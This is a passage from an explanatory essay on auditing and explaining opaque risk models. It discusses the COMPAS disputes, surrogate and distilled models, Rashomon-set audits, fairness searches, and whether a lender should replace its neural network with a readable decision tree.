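Northpointe answered that the published formula was a "clearly informal description", written for practitioners. Rudin, Wang and Coker took this as a sign that COMPAS does transform age, as they had conjectured, in their rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020). Northpointe also objected to a test in which the researchers had removed age from their surrogates to see whether the remainder still depended on age, because the surrogates still included age at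 first arrest, which overlaps with age. The researchers replied that they had found no dependence on age at first arrest either.

The two sides have moved closer on some facts. Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* disputed critics' claim that the risk score has 137 inputs, because most of those questionnaire items assess a defendant's needs. The rejoinder accepts that the violent-crime score uses at most 26. Northpointe also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the researchers had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, they found a somewhat clearer link between the general score and criminal history.

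The researchers' account of COMPAS is still a reconstruction, and they acknowledge that only the company can verify it. After they removed the effect of age, criminal history explained surprisingly little of the scores. That could mean COMPAS relies heavily on questionnaire answers, or that the researchers' data were flawed.

The dispute over the error rates is about fairness more than about how COMPAS works. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* argued that the error rates ignored the different rates of reoffending in the two groups, which were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants in ProPublica's data. These rates matter because of an identity that holds for any yes-or-no label:

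$$\text{FPR} = \frac{r}{1-r}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}) .$$

Here FPR is the share of non-reoffenders labelled higher risk, $r$ is the rate of reoffending, PPV is the share of people labelled higher risk who reoffend, and FNR is the share of reoffenders labelled low risk. The values for Black defendants give an FPR of 45%. If only $r$ changes, to the white defendants' 39%, the FPR falls to 27%. Most of the gap between 45% and the white defendants' 23% would therefore have appeared even if PPV and FNR had been the same in both groups. Because the calculation assumes equal FNRs, it cannot explain the gap in missed reoffenders.

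Rudin and colleagues add that a model based on age alone would be as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's standard. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also disputed the charge of bias. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important mistake in the data files ProPublica built to study reoffending within two years.

A surrogate can't establish whether COMPAS scored a particular person correctly. Rudin and colleagues found someone with 22 arrests and 40 charges who had the lowest possible score for violent crime. A surrogate can flag such a case as odd, but finding out whether a clerk mistyped something requires the actual inputs and formula. Glenn Rodríguez, who was denied parole after an error in his COMPAS form, knew which entry was wrong but could not show that it had changed his score, because the formula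 was secret.

### Comparing a model of the scores with a model of the outcomes

Tan and colleagues studied the same COMPAS data with distill-and-compare, fitting one transparent model to the scores and another to the actual outcomes. Both models are additive: each feature has its own curve, and a prediction is the sum of the curves' values, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of features. An auditor can therefore subtract one model from the other, feature by feature:

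$$d_i(x_i) = h_i^{\text{score}}(x_i) - h_i^{\text{outcome}}(x_i) .$$

A positive $d_i$ means that the scores assign more risk to that value of the feature than the outcomes justify. The researchers trained both models on data from the same people and calculated confidence intervals for the differences. The lender could not calculate such differences with two decision trees, because there is no obvious way to subtract one tree from another.

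To check the method, they applied it to a simple published rule for predicting whether someone stopped by New York police has a weapon. The rule gives three points for one circumstance and one point each for two others. The mimic recovered those weights and gave everything else a weight of zero.

On COMPAS, the two models showed similar effects for the number of prior offences but different effects for race. Compared with the outcomes, the scores overstated the risk for Black defendants and for women, and understated it for white defendants.

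These findings support a narrower claim than ProPublica's regression did. They concern the gap between scores and outcomes, and don't depend on COMPAS using race as an input. Tan and colleagues include race in their models because a system that isn't given race can still pick up racial patterns from correlated features such as income. The outcomes may themselves reflect discrimination, in which case the comparison would understate the bias in the scores.

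The method depends on a model that closely mimics the one being audited, and the researchers couldn't train one for COMPAS. Every type of model they tried, including random forests, missed the score by about 2 points on the 10-point scale. Adding 3,000 people to the data only reduced the error from 2.0 to 1.98.

The researchers suspected that the data lacked something COMPAS uses, and tested for this. If a missing feature affects the scores and also predicts reoffending, the mimic and the outcome model should tend to make large errors on the same people. The correlation between their errors was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS, but close to zero for the three other risk scores in the study.

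Rudin and colleagues object that the mimic's curves cannot be trusted in such a case because age, for example, will absorb the effect of missing questionnaire answers. The two reconstructions contradict each other on age. In the mimic, being 18 or 19 lowers the COMPAS score, while the fitted age curve gives the youngest defendants the most points. Only 3% of the people in the data were between 18 and 20, so the mimic had little data to learn from at those ages.

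The lender is better placed than either team because it has every input its network uses and can run the network on as many applications as it likes. It might look for the kind of mismatch found at Lending Club, a lending platform. Having a mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the time of the housing crisis, than it did later, but this change was much larger in the outcomes than in the platform's scores. Tan and colleagues suggest that Lending Club may have been slow to update its model.

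### Auditing many good models at once

Two studies from 2026 examined how much an audit's findings depend on which good model the auditor picks. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* looks at audits that decide, case by case, whether to accept a model's prediction or send the case to a human expert. Such an audit can miss a wrong prediction or waste an expert's time on a correct one. Each case has four possible outcomes for a given model, because the prediction can be right or wrong and the audit can accept it or send the case on. Comparing two models gives 16 combinations, and the two models have the same outcome in only four of them.

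The researchers used the average of all good models as their standard and compared smaller groups from the same set with it. They referred a case to an expert if the group's prediction was close to the cut-off or changed when they altered the input slightly. They tested language models on text and on tables of data. Auditing a group let through far fewer wrong predictions than auditing a single model, and it increased referrals moderately. Fairly small groups came close to the full set's results, but they tended to refer too few cases, so they saved work and missed more errors. All the models in a group can also make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't guarantee that a prediction is right.

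In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) tested explanations instead. They trained 85 models on Californian house prices and 85 on wine quality, then kept those whose squared error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 models for houses and 27 for wine. They applied SHAP and LIME, two popular methods that estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction, and checked the explanations by changing one feature at a time.

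| Check | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked feature failed to move the prediction more than the bottom-ranked one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Two models had different top features | 10% | 3% | 12% | under 1% |
| Supposedly irrelevant features that still mattered | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |

Different good models usually got the same top feature, which is encouraging for an auditor who can examine only one model. But where SHAP gave two models different top features, the models' behaviour did not match that difference in 76% of cases for houses and 66% for wine. Spieker and colleagues therefore suspect that many such differences come from the explanation method. The last row matters for the lender because an applicant's postcode may still affect the decision even if an explanation ranks it near the bottom.

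The low rate of disagreement may not hold elsewhere. The 16 house-price models were all boosted trees, and both datasets are simple. The amount of training data also matters. Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (*Can we Agree?*, 2023) used SHAP to compare good models on five datasets. They found that the models' explanations varied widely with fewer than 128 training cases and gradually converged as more were added.

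### An alternative as evidence against necessity

The tree's good audit does suggest that the lender may not need the network. This holds even if the two models work differently, because the lender needs only one readable model that does the job as well as the network.

Critics of COMPAS argue that accuracy can't justify the problems of a secret score if a readable model predicts equally well. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) lists these problems, including possible violations of due process and the difficulty of checking that a score used the right inputs. Rudin and colleagues show how small an equally accurate readable model can be with one that predicts arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for people aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. They don't recommend using it, but anyone can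 see what it does and criticise it.

However, the alternative has to serve every purpose the original is used for. Northpointe defended COMPAS partly by saying that it contains many scores for different purposes, and a rule that only predicts arrest replaces just some of them. The lender faces a similar problem if it also uses the network's probabilities to set interest rates. A tree with seven leaves can produce at most seven different probabilities, which may be too few for pricing even if the tree approves the right people.

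#### Searching for a less discriminatory model

The argument from alternatives also appears in American discrimination law. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) describes the three steps of a disparate-impact case. First, a plaintiff shows that a company's system gives loans, jobs or housing to different groups at different rates. The company then argues that the system is a business necessity, typically because it is the most accurate one available. Finally, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would meet the same need. Some legal scholars argue that companies should have to look for such alternatives themselves, since many equally accurate models usually exist.

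A search can succeed because reversing decisions about borderline applicants adds few errors. If an applicant's true chance of repaying is $p$, reversing the decision most likely to be correct adds $|1-2p|$ expected errors, which is close to zero when $p$ is near 0.5. Suppose the lender approves 100 of 200 applicants from one group and 560 of 800 others, so the ratio of approval rates is 0.50/0.70, or 0.71. If 20 of the refused applicants in the first group have a 45% to 50% chance of repaying, approving them adds at most two expected errors. Expected accuracy falls by at most 0.2 percentage points, and the ratio rises to 0.86.

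Dai and colleagues found that the fairest model in a Rashomon set is usually much fairer than one picked at random, so a lender that chooses by accuracy alone will probably miss it. Tolerating a larger loss of accuracy gives the lender many more models to choose from. But on large datasets the average model in the set loses about as much accuracy as the lender tolerates, so a lender that tolerates a one-point loss can expect to lose about one point.

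Their mathematics covers every possible assignment of decisions to the people in a dataset, including assignments that no training method could produce. A real lender doesn't know each applicant's true chance of repaying and cannot approve people because of their group, so it has to find permitted features that lead to similar decisions. Dai and colleagues cite Laufer and others, who prove that finding the fairest model is computationally hard in general and warn that a model that looks fairer on the data used in the search may not be fairer for new applicants. As with the best of 20 trees, the lender should test the model it chooses on fresh data.

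The calculation above also treats a default and a wrongly refused customer as equally costly, which no bank would do. The fairer model is sometimes clearly less accurate, as Alcarva's logistic regression was, so a lender with that data could still argue that it needed the neural network. A failed search for a fairer model of equal accuracy would not prove the lender right, since the search may have missed one.

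### Is the audited model the one in use?

Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) warn in *Adversarial Multiplicity* that a firm can choose among equally accurate models to suit its own interests, and that an auditor who can only query the chosen model may not notice. Among other remedies, they recommend that the firm preregister its plan for training and selecting models. An auditor with the code and data can then check that the chosen model came from that plan.

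Even an honest audit of the right model is of little use if the lender later runs a different one. The simplest safeguard is a version commitment, in which the lender publishes a cryptographic hash of its model before the audit. The hash is a short string computed from the model file, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. It should also cover the approval cut-off and the code that prepares the inputs, because the same network with a different cut-off approves different people.

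The commitment fixes which model the auditor examined, but it doesn't show that the lender's servers run it. To test that, the auditor can draw past decisions at random and rerun them through the committed model. If a share $q$ of all decisions doesn't match, a sample of $n$ will miss every mismatch with probability about $(1-q)^n$. With 1% mismatched, a sample of 300 will include at least one mismatch 95% of the time. The auditor needs a complete log to draw from, and should allow for tiny differences in the scores a network produces on different computers.

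Hardware attestation provides evidence while the system is running. Some processors can run a program in a protected area, compute a hash of what they have loaded and sign it with a key stored in the chip. The auditor compares the signed hash with the published one. This works only if the chip's maker is trustworthy and nobody has broken the protection. Even then, the attestation doesn't show whether the lender sends every application to that machine or acts on its answers.

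With a cryptographic proof, the auditor doesn't have to trust the hardware. The lender attaches a proof to each decision showing that the committed model produces this output from this input, and anyone can check it without seeing the model's weights. Producing the proof takes far more computation than running the model, which is a serious obstacle for large networks but a minor one for small trees. The proof doesn't show that the applicant's income was entered correctly or that the model is fair.

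Firms can also prove how they trained a model. Chou and colleagues point out that such a proof shows only that a training run could have produced the model. The firm supplies the data and may have chosen it to get a particular result. The proof also gives no information about other models that the firm trained and discarded.

If the lender uses the tree to make decisions and publishes it, applicants can do much of the checking themselves. An applicant with a copy of the tree and their own file can work out the decision by hand and complain if the lender's letter gives a different one.

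## Whether to explain the original or replace it

Applicants can check a published tree against their own letters only if the tree makes the decisions. If the lender keeps its network and publishes the tree as an explanation, an applicant who works through the tree learns only what the tree would have decided. The lender therefore has to choose between explaining its network and replacing it. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, argues for replacement, mainly through a dilemma about explanations.

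### Rudin's dilemma

The dilemma applies to any readable model that someone builds to explain an opaque one. It has four steps:

1. The explanation either matches the original completely or it doesn't.
2. If it matches completely, it can do the original's job, so nobody needs the original.
3. If it doesn't, it misdescribes the original for some inputs.
4. Readers who don't know where it does so cannot trust the explanation, and therefore cannot trust the original.

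The second step works only if people can read the matching model. A tree that gave the network's output for every possible applicant would make the network unnecessary, even if the two worked differently inside. But an exact copy might need millions of leaves, and the lender would then have replaced the network with another model that people can't read.

The third step is true of surrogates, which give an output for every input, but not of narrower statements such as "the network would have approved you with €1,000 less debt". The lender can verify that statement by running the network on the changed application. However, many such statements may be true of one applicant, and the lender chooses which to send. Sullivan (2024) points out in *SIDEs* that advice about what an applicant can change may hide that something unchangeable, such as gender, mattered most.

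The fourth step is the weakest. The lender can run both models to find where they disagree, though it can't see where they agree for different reasons. A bad explanation also doesn't make the network untrustworthy, since the lender may have years of test results for it. Some philosophers Sullivan cites would base trust on this kind of reliability, without explanations. The dilemma therefore gives a good reason not to base trust in the network on its surrogate, but it doesn't rule out other reasons for trust.

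A student that outperforms the original strengthens the case for replacement. The owner of a black box can normally argue for keeping it because it is more accurate than its imperfect explanation. The lender cannot argue this, because its tree predicts better than the original. The tree also cannot be a perfect explanation of the original, since a more accurate student must make some different predictions.

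### The argument for replacement

The argument for replacing the network assumes that the tree is at least as accurate as the network where the lender will use it, that its overseers can read it, and that the lender loses nothing else of value by switching. If all three are true, the lender has no reason to keep the network.

Replacing the original with a readable model also makes troubleshooting easier. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* notes that staff who keep a black box and a surrogate have two models to troubleshoot. Users can also see what a readable model leaves out. According to the essay, COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, and many judges may not know that they have to allow for it themselves.

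Simple models also need fewer inputs, which leaves less room for typing errors. The essay assumes that clerks get 1% of entries wrong and that COMPAS needs at least 130 entries. At that rate, $1-0.99^{130}$, or 73%, of questionnaires contain at least one error. The critics later accepted that the violent-crime score uses at most 26 inputs, which lowers the figure to 23%. For a rule that uses only age, sex and prior offences, it is 3%.

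Interpreting a model can make the next version more accurate. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the team could interpret its models, it found faults in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. The most accurate models ended up being sparse.

#### Is the tree accurate where it matters?

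A tree can be better overall and still fail people in unusual situations. One standard way to fit a small model, which the essay describes, is to choose the model $f$ that minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[f(x_i)\ne y_i]+\lambda\cdot\text{size}(f) .$$

The first term is the error rate on the training cases, the size of a tree is its number of leaves, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each leaf. With $\lambda=0.01$, an extra leaf has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point. If recently widowed applicants make up 0.5% of the training cases, a leaf just for them can reduce it by at most 0.5 percentage points, so it isn't worth adding even if the tree gets every one of them wrong. A network has no such penalty per rule, so it may treat them correctly.

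The lender can lower $\lambda$, which makes the tree larger, or give these applicants more weight in training, but it first has to notice the problem. Before switching, it should therefore compare the two models on every group it can identify and have someone read a sample of the cases that only the network gets right.

#### Can its overseers still read it?

Adding leaves for rare cases soon conflicts with the second premise. Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) note in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that decision trees and similar models count as explainable because their features are usually hand-made and have a clear meaning, but warn that these models may stop being explainable if they grow without limit.

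The label "interpretable" can also mislead buyers. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) observes that designers often make only part of a model readable. Some networks, for example, answer a question by running a readable chain of steps such as "find", "filter" and "take the largest number", but each step is a small black box that may not do what its name suggests. A lender that switched to such a model would still have much of its original problem.

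#### What else could the lender lose?

The lender may need good probabilities as well as good decisions. A model is calibrated if, among applicants to whom it gives an 80% chance of repaying, about 80% repay. Accuracy doesn't measure this, and a student can inherit poor calibration from its teacher. Suppose the network gives the applicants in one leaf an average of 0.90, but only 80% of them repay. A tree trained on targets that are 80% network score and 20% outcome will give that leaf

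$$0.8\times0.90+0.2\times0.80=0.88 .$$

The remedy is easy. The lender can keep the tree's questions and recalculate the value of each leaf from repayment records alone.

Upkeep is harder. When the economy changes, the lender has to retrain the tree, and if it has retired the network, it has no current teacher to train the tree from. Trees are also sensitive to small changes in the training data. Páez notes in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* that changing a question near the top affects the whole tree. A yearly update could therefore produce a new set of rules for staff to learn and auditors to review. Updating only the leaf values keeps the rules familiar, but they may gradually become outdated.

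A published tree may also be easier to game. Rudin's essay replies that a well-designed score rewards real improvement, so people who try to raise it will become better borrowers. This is true of paying off debt, but if the tree uses the balance on a credit card, an applicant can move the debt elsewhere for a week. A model with only six questions makes this kind of gaming easier because the applicant has fewer answers to fake.

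Finally, readable models take skill and time to build. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) describes a trade-off between interpretability and the specialist work it requires, and Madsen and colleagues argue that many companies lack the necessary expertise. Rudin accepts that the effort is significant but considers it a smaller burden than a flawed model in high-stakes work. The lender already has its tree, so most of this work is done.

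#### Images and text

The argument is much weaker for raw images and text. Rudin suggests that if a black box can find a hidden pattern in the data, an interpretable model might find it too. Crook and colleagues think this unlikely in some fields. Researchers spent decades designing features for images and language by hand, and networks that learn their own features then clearly outperformed the hand-designed ones. People recognise faces easily but cannot write down how they do it in terms of pixels.

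They also question the argument that a large set of good models probably contains a simple one. Nobody has shown that the set is large in every field, or that a large set must include a readable model. Even if one exists, finding it may take too long, because finding the best decision tree is computationally hard in general. Such searches are sometimes quick in practice, though. The CORELS algorithm took under a minute to find the best short list of rules for the Florida data on reoffending.

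These objections narrow the case for replacement, but they don't apply to a lender that has already found a good tree. That lender only has to show that the tree still outperforms the original model on new applicants.

### The argument for overseeing the original

While the network decides applications, the staff have reason to oversee it, because oversight is meant to prevent and repair bad decisions and the network makes the decisions. As *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) warns, a surrogate can mislead the staff about those decisions even if it is almost as accurate as the network.

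A surrogate can also imitate the network less accurately for some groups of people than for others. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) measured how closely simple models imitated black boxes on four datasets, and found gaps in fidelity of up to 7% between groups. The gap was larger in the earlier example of 100 self-employed applicants among 1,000, where the lender's tree had a fidelity of 74% for the self-employed and about 90% for everyone else. Staff who relied on that tree would understand the network least well for the self-employed.

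The need to correct decisions is an even clearer reason. Suppose the staff find an unfair question in the tree and remove it. If the tree is only a surrogate, every applicant will get the same decision as before. To change those decisions, the staff have to retrain the network, adjust its cut-off or override it.

Overseers can test the network on made-up applications, track its errors by group and examine its internal workings without understanding all of it. Crook and colleagues argue that Rudin underestimates methods that use a model's internals, and that researchers can check whether such methods are faithful. One check tested whether highlighted regions of an image reflected what the network had learned, and two methods passed while a third failed. An incomplete explanation can still expose a fault, for example by showing that a network relies on something irrelevant.

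### Why both arguments can be right

The lender can accept both arguments, because the first is about which model to deploy and the second is about which model to oversee once one is deployed. It should replace the network with the tree if the three premises hold, and oversee the network until the switch is complete. After that, it should oversee the tree, because the tree will be making the decisions.

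Whether to explain a model and whether to replace it are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse. Rudin (2019), in *Don't debug your black box, replace it*, recommends deploying interpretable models instead of black boxes, and argues that interpretable models are easier to debug and debate. But validating a new model and changing a bank's systems might take nine months. The existing network would decide thousands of applications in that time, so someone would still have to look for its errors.

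The opposite mistake is to think that because the staff must oversee the network, the lender should keep it. The difficulty of overseeing a model is a reason against deploying it, so the lender should count that cost when it compares the two. (If it uses the network for some applicants and the tree for others, it has two deployed models.)

### Can a false model still explain?

Several philosophers think the dilemma demands too much of explanations, because science often explains things with models known to be false. The ideal gas law treats the particles of a gas as if they never interacted, yet it helps explain how gases behave. Philosophers call such a deliberate distortion an idealization. According to Sullivan, the philosopher Will Fleisher argued in 2022 that some methods for explaining black boxes work the same way, by simplifying the model, indicating which features made a difference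 to a decision, and focusing on one causal pattern.

Sullivan agrees that an idealization isn't bad just because it is false, but wants a way to tell useful ones from deceptive ones. A Dutch model of nitrogen pollution contained a deceptive one. To save computation, it assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The model therefore attributed too large a share of the pollution to farms, and the modellers later removed the assumption. The gas law is a useful idealization because what it leaves out hardly matters at low pressure and high temperature.

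Sullivan proposes four checks. The explanation needs a suitable purpose, a justified kind of idealization, a test that it passes, and users who understand its limits. One kind, minimalist idealization, may distort only features that make no difference to the result. If $b(x)$ is the black box's output and $e(x)$ the explanation model's, Sullivan suggests three possible tests for it:

- **Map:** $e(x)=b(x)$ for every input.
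- **Elimination:** removing any of the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant leaves the black box's output unchanged.
- **Probability:** one of these conditions holds with a probability above some threshold.

Any student that is more accurate than its original fails the map test. The lender's tree has a fidelity of 88%, so it would pass a probabilistic version of the test with an 80% threshold. Sullivan thinks 80% may be too low for people who want the actual reason for a decision, although a probable reason could be enough for engineers looking for bugs.

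For the elimination test, suppose the network uses 40 facts and the tree uses six. The staff would remove the other 34 from an application and see whether the network's decision changed. Strictly, they should try every combination of the 34, but there are about 17 billion, so in practice they would have to try a sample. They would also have to decide how to "remove" a fact, since the network needs a value for each one. They could substitute an average or another applicant's value, and the choice might affect the result. Sullivan knew of no experiment that matched this test.

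#### What happens when the student is better

The tree has a deeper problem as an idealization of the network. When the tree approves an applicant whom the network refuses, the tree must have left out or distorted something that made a difference to the network's decision, which minimalist idealization doesn't allow. This is a problem even if the tree is right about the applicant, because the tree is supposed to explain the network.

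A surrogate can be more accurate than its target because the target is itself a model of something else. This problem doesn't arise with the gas law, which can't be more accurate than the gas it describes. Sullivan distinguishes how an explanation represents a model from how a model represents the world. The lender's tree may be a good idealization of repayment but a poor one of the network.

The distinction also affects how the lender should train its tree. Including true outcomes in the training targets helps a replacement but makes a surrogate less faithful. If the lender wants both, it should train one tree on the network's outputs alone and another with the outcomes included.

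#### Surrogates as toy models

Páez defends surrogates on more practical grounds, comparing the simplest ones to the toy models that scientists use to get a basic grasp of something complicated. He doesn't think surrogates fit the usual types of idealization. Physicists can hope to remove some simplifications as their methods improve, but a surrogate without its simplifications would become the model it was meant to explain. He judges surrogates by whether people can use them to reason correctly about the original.

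Páez sets two conditions. A surrogate has to approximate its target's performance reasonably well, and user studies have to show that people understand it. The first condition must refer to fidelity, because a tree could match the network's accuracy while getting different applicants right. Researchers often neglect the second. Páez cites a survey in which only 36 of 117 papers evaluating one type of explanation included user studies.

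The lender could test its tree in this way by giving it to loan officers and asking them how the network would decide some altered applications. If they usually answered correctly, the tree would be a useful guide to the network despite its errors. A more accurate tree would give them the wrong answer whenever it disagreed with the network, so a less accurate but more faithful tree might do better on this test.

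Two of Páez's three main examples are closer to replacements than to surrogates. One is a checklist for deciding whether to release defendants before trial. It uses only age and previous failures to appear in court, and on data from 165,000 cases it did as well as a random forest with 64 features. Its designers fitted it directly to the data, so it doesn't explain the forest. A court could use it instead of the forest. The third example, a tree for diabetes risk, does come from a random forest, and was less accurate than the forest.

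Sullivan suggests that several imperfect explanations might work better together, just as chemists use incompatible models of chemical bonds for different purposes. But someone would still have to decide how to weigh conflicting explanations, and several at once can confuse people. Sullivan therefore thinks this approach may suit engineers who audit models better than the general public.

The philosophers make a good case that an imperfect surrogate can teach people something about a black box. This justifies using surrogates with care when the original has to stay, but it does not justify keeping the original. Physicists idealize gases because they cannot replace real gases with simpler ones, but the lender can replace its network.

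### Who has to prove what?

If the lender and a critic disagree about whether a readable model is good enough, the outcome may depend on who has to produce the evidence. Rudin's essay proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, no organisation should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter version, in which the deployer must prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists.

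The difference matters because a failed search cannot prove that no such model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* accepts that, under the stricter rule, organisations would rarely if ever use black boxes for high-stakes decisions. A more practical rule would require a serious search. Rudin and colleagues recommend measuring how well black boxes can perform, then trying to match that performance with interpretable methods from the 2020s. Trying only the standard tree algorithm from 1984 wouldn't be enough, since it rarely finds a near-best tree.

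The lender can do that search more easily than its applicants can, because it has the data, the network and the engineers. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) points out that opacity also makes it hard for people to prove that a model harmed them. An explanation of the black box may not be enough to show what caused the harm.

In *The Right to a Glass Box*, Garrett and Rudin (2024) make a similar case about criminal trials. They want courts to presume that any AI used in a criminal case should be interpretable, and to make the government justify exceptions. Courts have often done the opposite. New York's highest court accepted proprietary DNA software partly because of studies by its developer, and required the defence to show a specific need for access. In another case, a federal judge ordered New York City's medical examiner to disclose its DNA software's code. Concerns about accuracy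 then emerged, and the software went out of use.

Garrett also bases the argument on due process, telling Duke Law School (2026) that a black box "offers no notice" to people whose liberty or property the government wants to take. However, The Regulatory Review's *The Dangers of AI in the Courtroom* (2025) reports that Garrett and Rudin accept that there may be a compelling case for black boxes in limited circumstances, such as national security.

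A private lender doesn't have the same duties as a court, but it already has a readable model that did better than the network in its own test, so the critic doesn't need to find one. The lender should have to give a specific reason for keeping the network, such as the tree's 14-point deficit among the self-employed, and show that it cannot fix that problem in the tree.

This rule could discourage lenders from looking for a good student in the first place, because they would have to explain themselves if they found one. A second, weaker proposal in Rudin's essay would help by requiring any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurately interpretable methods perform on the same task. Lenders would then have to look, and regulators and critics could judge whether a lender had tried hard enough.

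## What to oversee when both models stay in use

If the lender keeps both its network and its tree for good, it is less obvious which model makes the decisions. As a simple test, a model needs oversight if changing it could change a decision, either now or after the next retraining.

Once the staff have confirmed which models the system runs, they can apply the test to a copy of it. They alter one model's outputs, leave everything else alone, rerun past applications and count the decisions that change. Then they retrain whatever the lender normally retrains and count again. Loan officers are part of the system too, so if they look at a model's output before deciding, the staff have to ask whether a different output would have changed the officers' decisions. The counts also give a rough idea of how much attention each model needs.

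### The original decides and the student explains

If the network makes the decisions and the tree is used only to explain them, changing the tree doesn't change any decisions, so staff should concentrate on the network. They should also track the tree's fidelity to the network and make a new tree whenever they retrain the network, because the old tree describes the network as it was before retraining.

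The tree also needs oversight once people act on its explanations, even though it never scores an applicant for the lender. Suppose a loan officer can override a refusal and consults the tree first. The officer may let the refusal stand if the tree attributes it to missed payments, but approve the loan if the tree attributes it to a debt that the officer knows the applicant has repaid. A different tree could therefore lead to a different decision.

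A tree in this role has to show why the network produced an output, as well as predict the output. In *Joint learning of interpretation and distillation*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2020) trained a student to imitate both its teacher's predictions and how much each feature had contributed to them. They report that both the student's explanations and its predictions improved. But their teacher was a collection of decision trees, where software can trace a feature's contribution along the path that a case takes. The lender's teacher is a network, which has no such path.

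### The student decides and passes on uncertain cases

The lender could let the tree decide clear cases and send the rest to the network. Say that two of the tree's seven leaves have values close to 0.5, and that 200 of the 1,000 test applicants fall into them. The results might be:

| | Decided by the tree | Decided by the network |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 |
| Correct decisions | 630 | 124 |
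| Correct if the other model had decided | 596 | 110 |

Together the models are right about 754 applicants, or 75.4%, compared with 74% for the tree alone and 72% for the network alone. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) defines a hybrid system's transparency as the share of cases that the interpretable model handles, which is 80% here. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) uses this measure to plot accuracy against transparency. The lender could raise transparency from 80% to 100% by using the tree for every applicant. Accuracy would then fall by 1.4 percentage points, which the lender may well find acceptable.

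Both models need oversight, because a change to either could change decisions. The staff should test the network on the kind of applicant it receives, because it gets only 62% of the 200 uncertain cases right, ten points below its overall accuracy. It decides a fifth of the applications but makes almost a third of the system's errors (76 of 246).

The overall transparency can also hide large differences between groups. If 60 of the 100 self-employed applicants fall into the two uncertain leaves, the network decides their applications and they get no readable reason.

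The rule that decides which cases go to the network also needs oversight. Suppose the lender passes on every leaf with a value between 0.4 and 0.6. If a yearly update moves one leaf from 0.59 to 0.61, the applicants in that leaf no longer go to the network. Replacing the network can affect the interpretable model too. *Hybrid Predictive Model* fits the interpretable part around the predictions of a particular black box, so a new black box may need a new interpretable part.

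### The student decides but needs the original every time

In some systems a readable model makes every prediction, but only with the black box's help. *Interpretable AI with Local Distillation* describes one that fits a new linear model for each new case. For a numerical outcome, it works as follows:

1. The software compares the teacher with a single linear model for everyone, using past cases that it held out when fitting each model. It divides the linear model's squared error by the teacher's to get a ratio, $\mu$. If $\mu$ is 1 or less, the teacher doesn't help, and the method uses the single linear model for every case.
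2. Otherwise, the software gets the teacher's prediction $t^*$ for the new case. It gives each past case $j$ a weight that depends on how close the teacher's prediction for that case, $t_j$, is to $t^*$.
3. It adds an artificial case, called the anchor, which has the new case's features and the teacher's prediction as its outcome.
4. It fits a linear model to the weighted past cases and the anchor. This linear model alone makes the prediction.

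The weights are

$$w_j \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{(t_j-t^*)^2}{s^2}\right), \qquad \sum_j w_j = 1,$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the teacher's predictions. A past case whose prediction is one standard deviation away from $t^*$ gets 37% of the weight of one with the same prediction. At two standard deviations it gets 2%. The new case's coefficients $\beta$ then minimise

$$\tfrac12\sum_j w_j\,(y_j-x_j^{\top}\beta)^2+\frac{\mu}{2\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}}\,(t^*-x^{*\top}\beta)^2+\text{penalty}(\beta), \qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_j w_j^2}.$$

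The first term fits the past cases, and the second, the anchor, pulls the prediction for the new case, $x^{*\top}\beta$, towards the teacher's. The penalty keeps the coefficients small and can set some to zero. The effective sample size, $n_{\text{eff}}$, is low when a few past cases have most of the weight. The anchor is therefore stronger when the new case has few close neighbours or when the teacher is much better than the single linear model.

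The researchers tried this on predicting the fuel economy of cars in miles per gallon. They trained on 235 cars with eight features each and tested on 157 others, using a tabular foundation model as the teacher. The mean squared error was 10.81 for the single linear model, 5.25 for the teacher and 5.59 for the local models. The local models achieved 94% of the teacher's improvement over the single linear model, and 94% was also the median across 17 benchmark datasets. On a breast cancer dataset, the local models had a slightly lower error than the teacher, 0.148 against 0.150.

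The local models also showed patterns that the single linear model missed. The number of cylinders helped predict fuel economy among the least efficient cars but not among the most efficient, and the single model did not use it.

Anyone can read the coefficients for a particular car, but the black box strongly influences them. On the car data, $\mu$ was 2.03 and the median effective sample size was 141, so the anchor typically had a weight of $2.03/\sqrt{141}$, or 0.17, about 40 times the weight given to an average training car. The black box also determines which cars count as similar.

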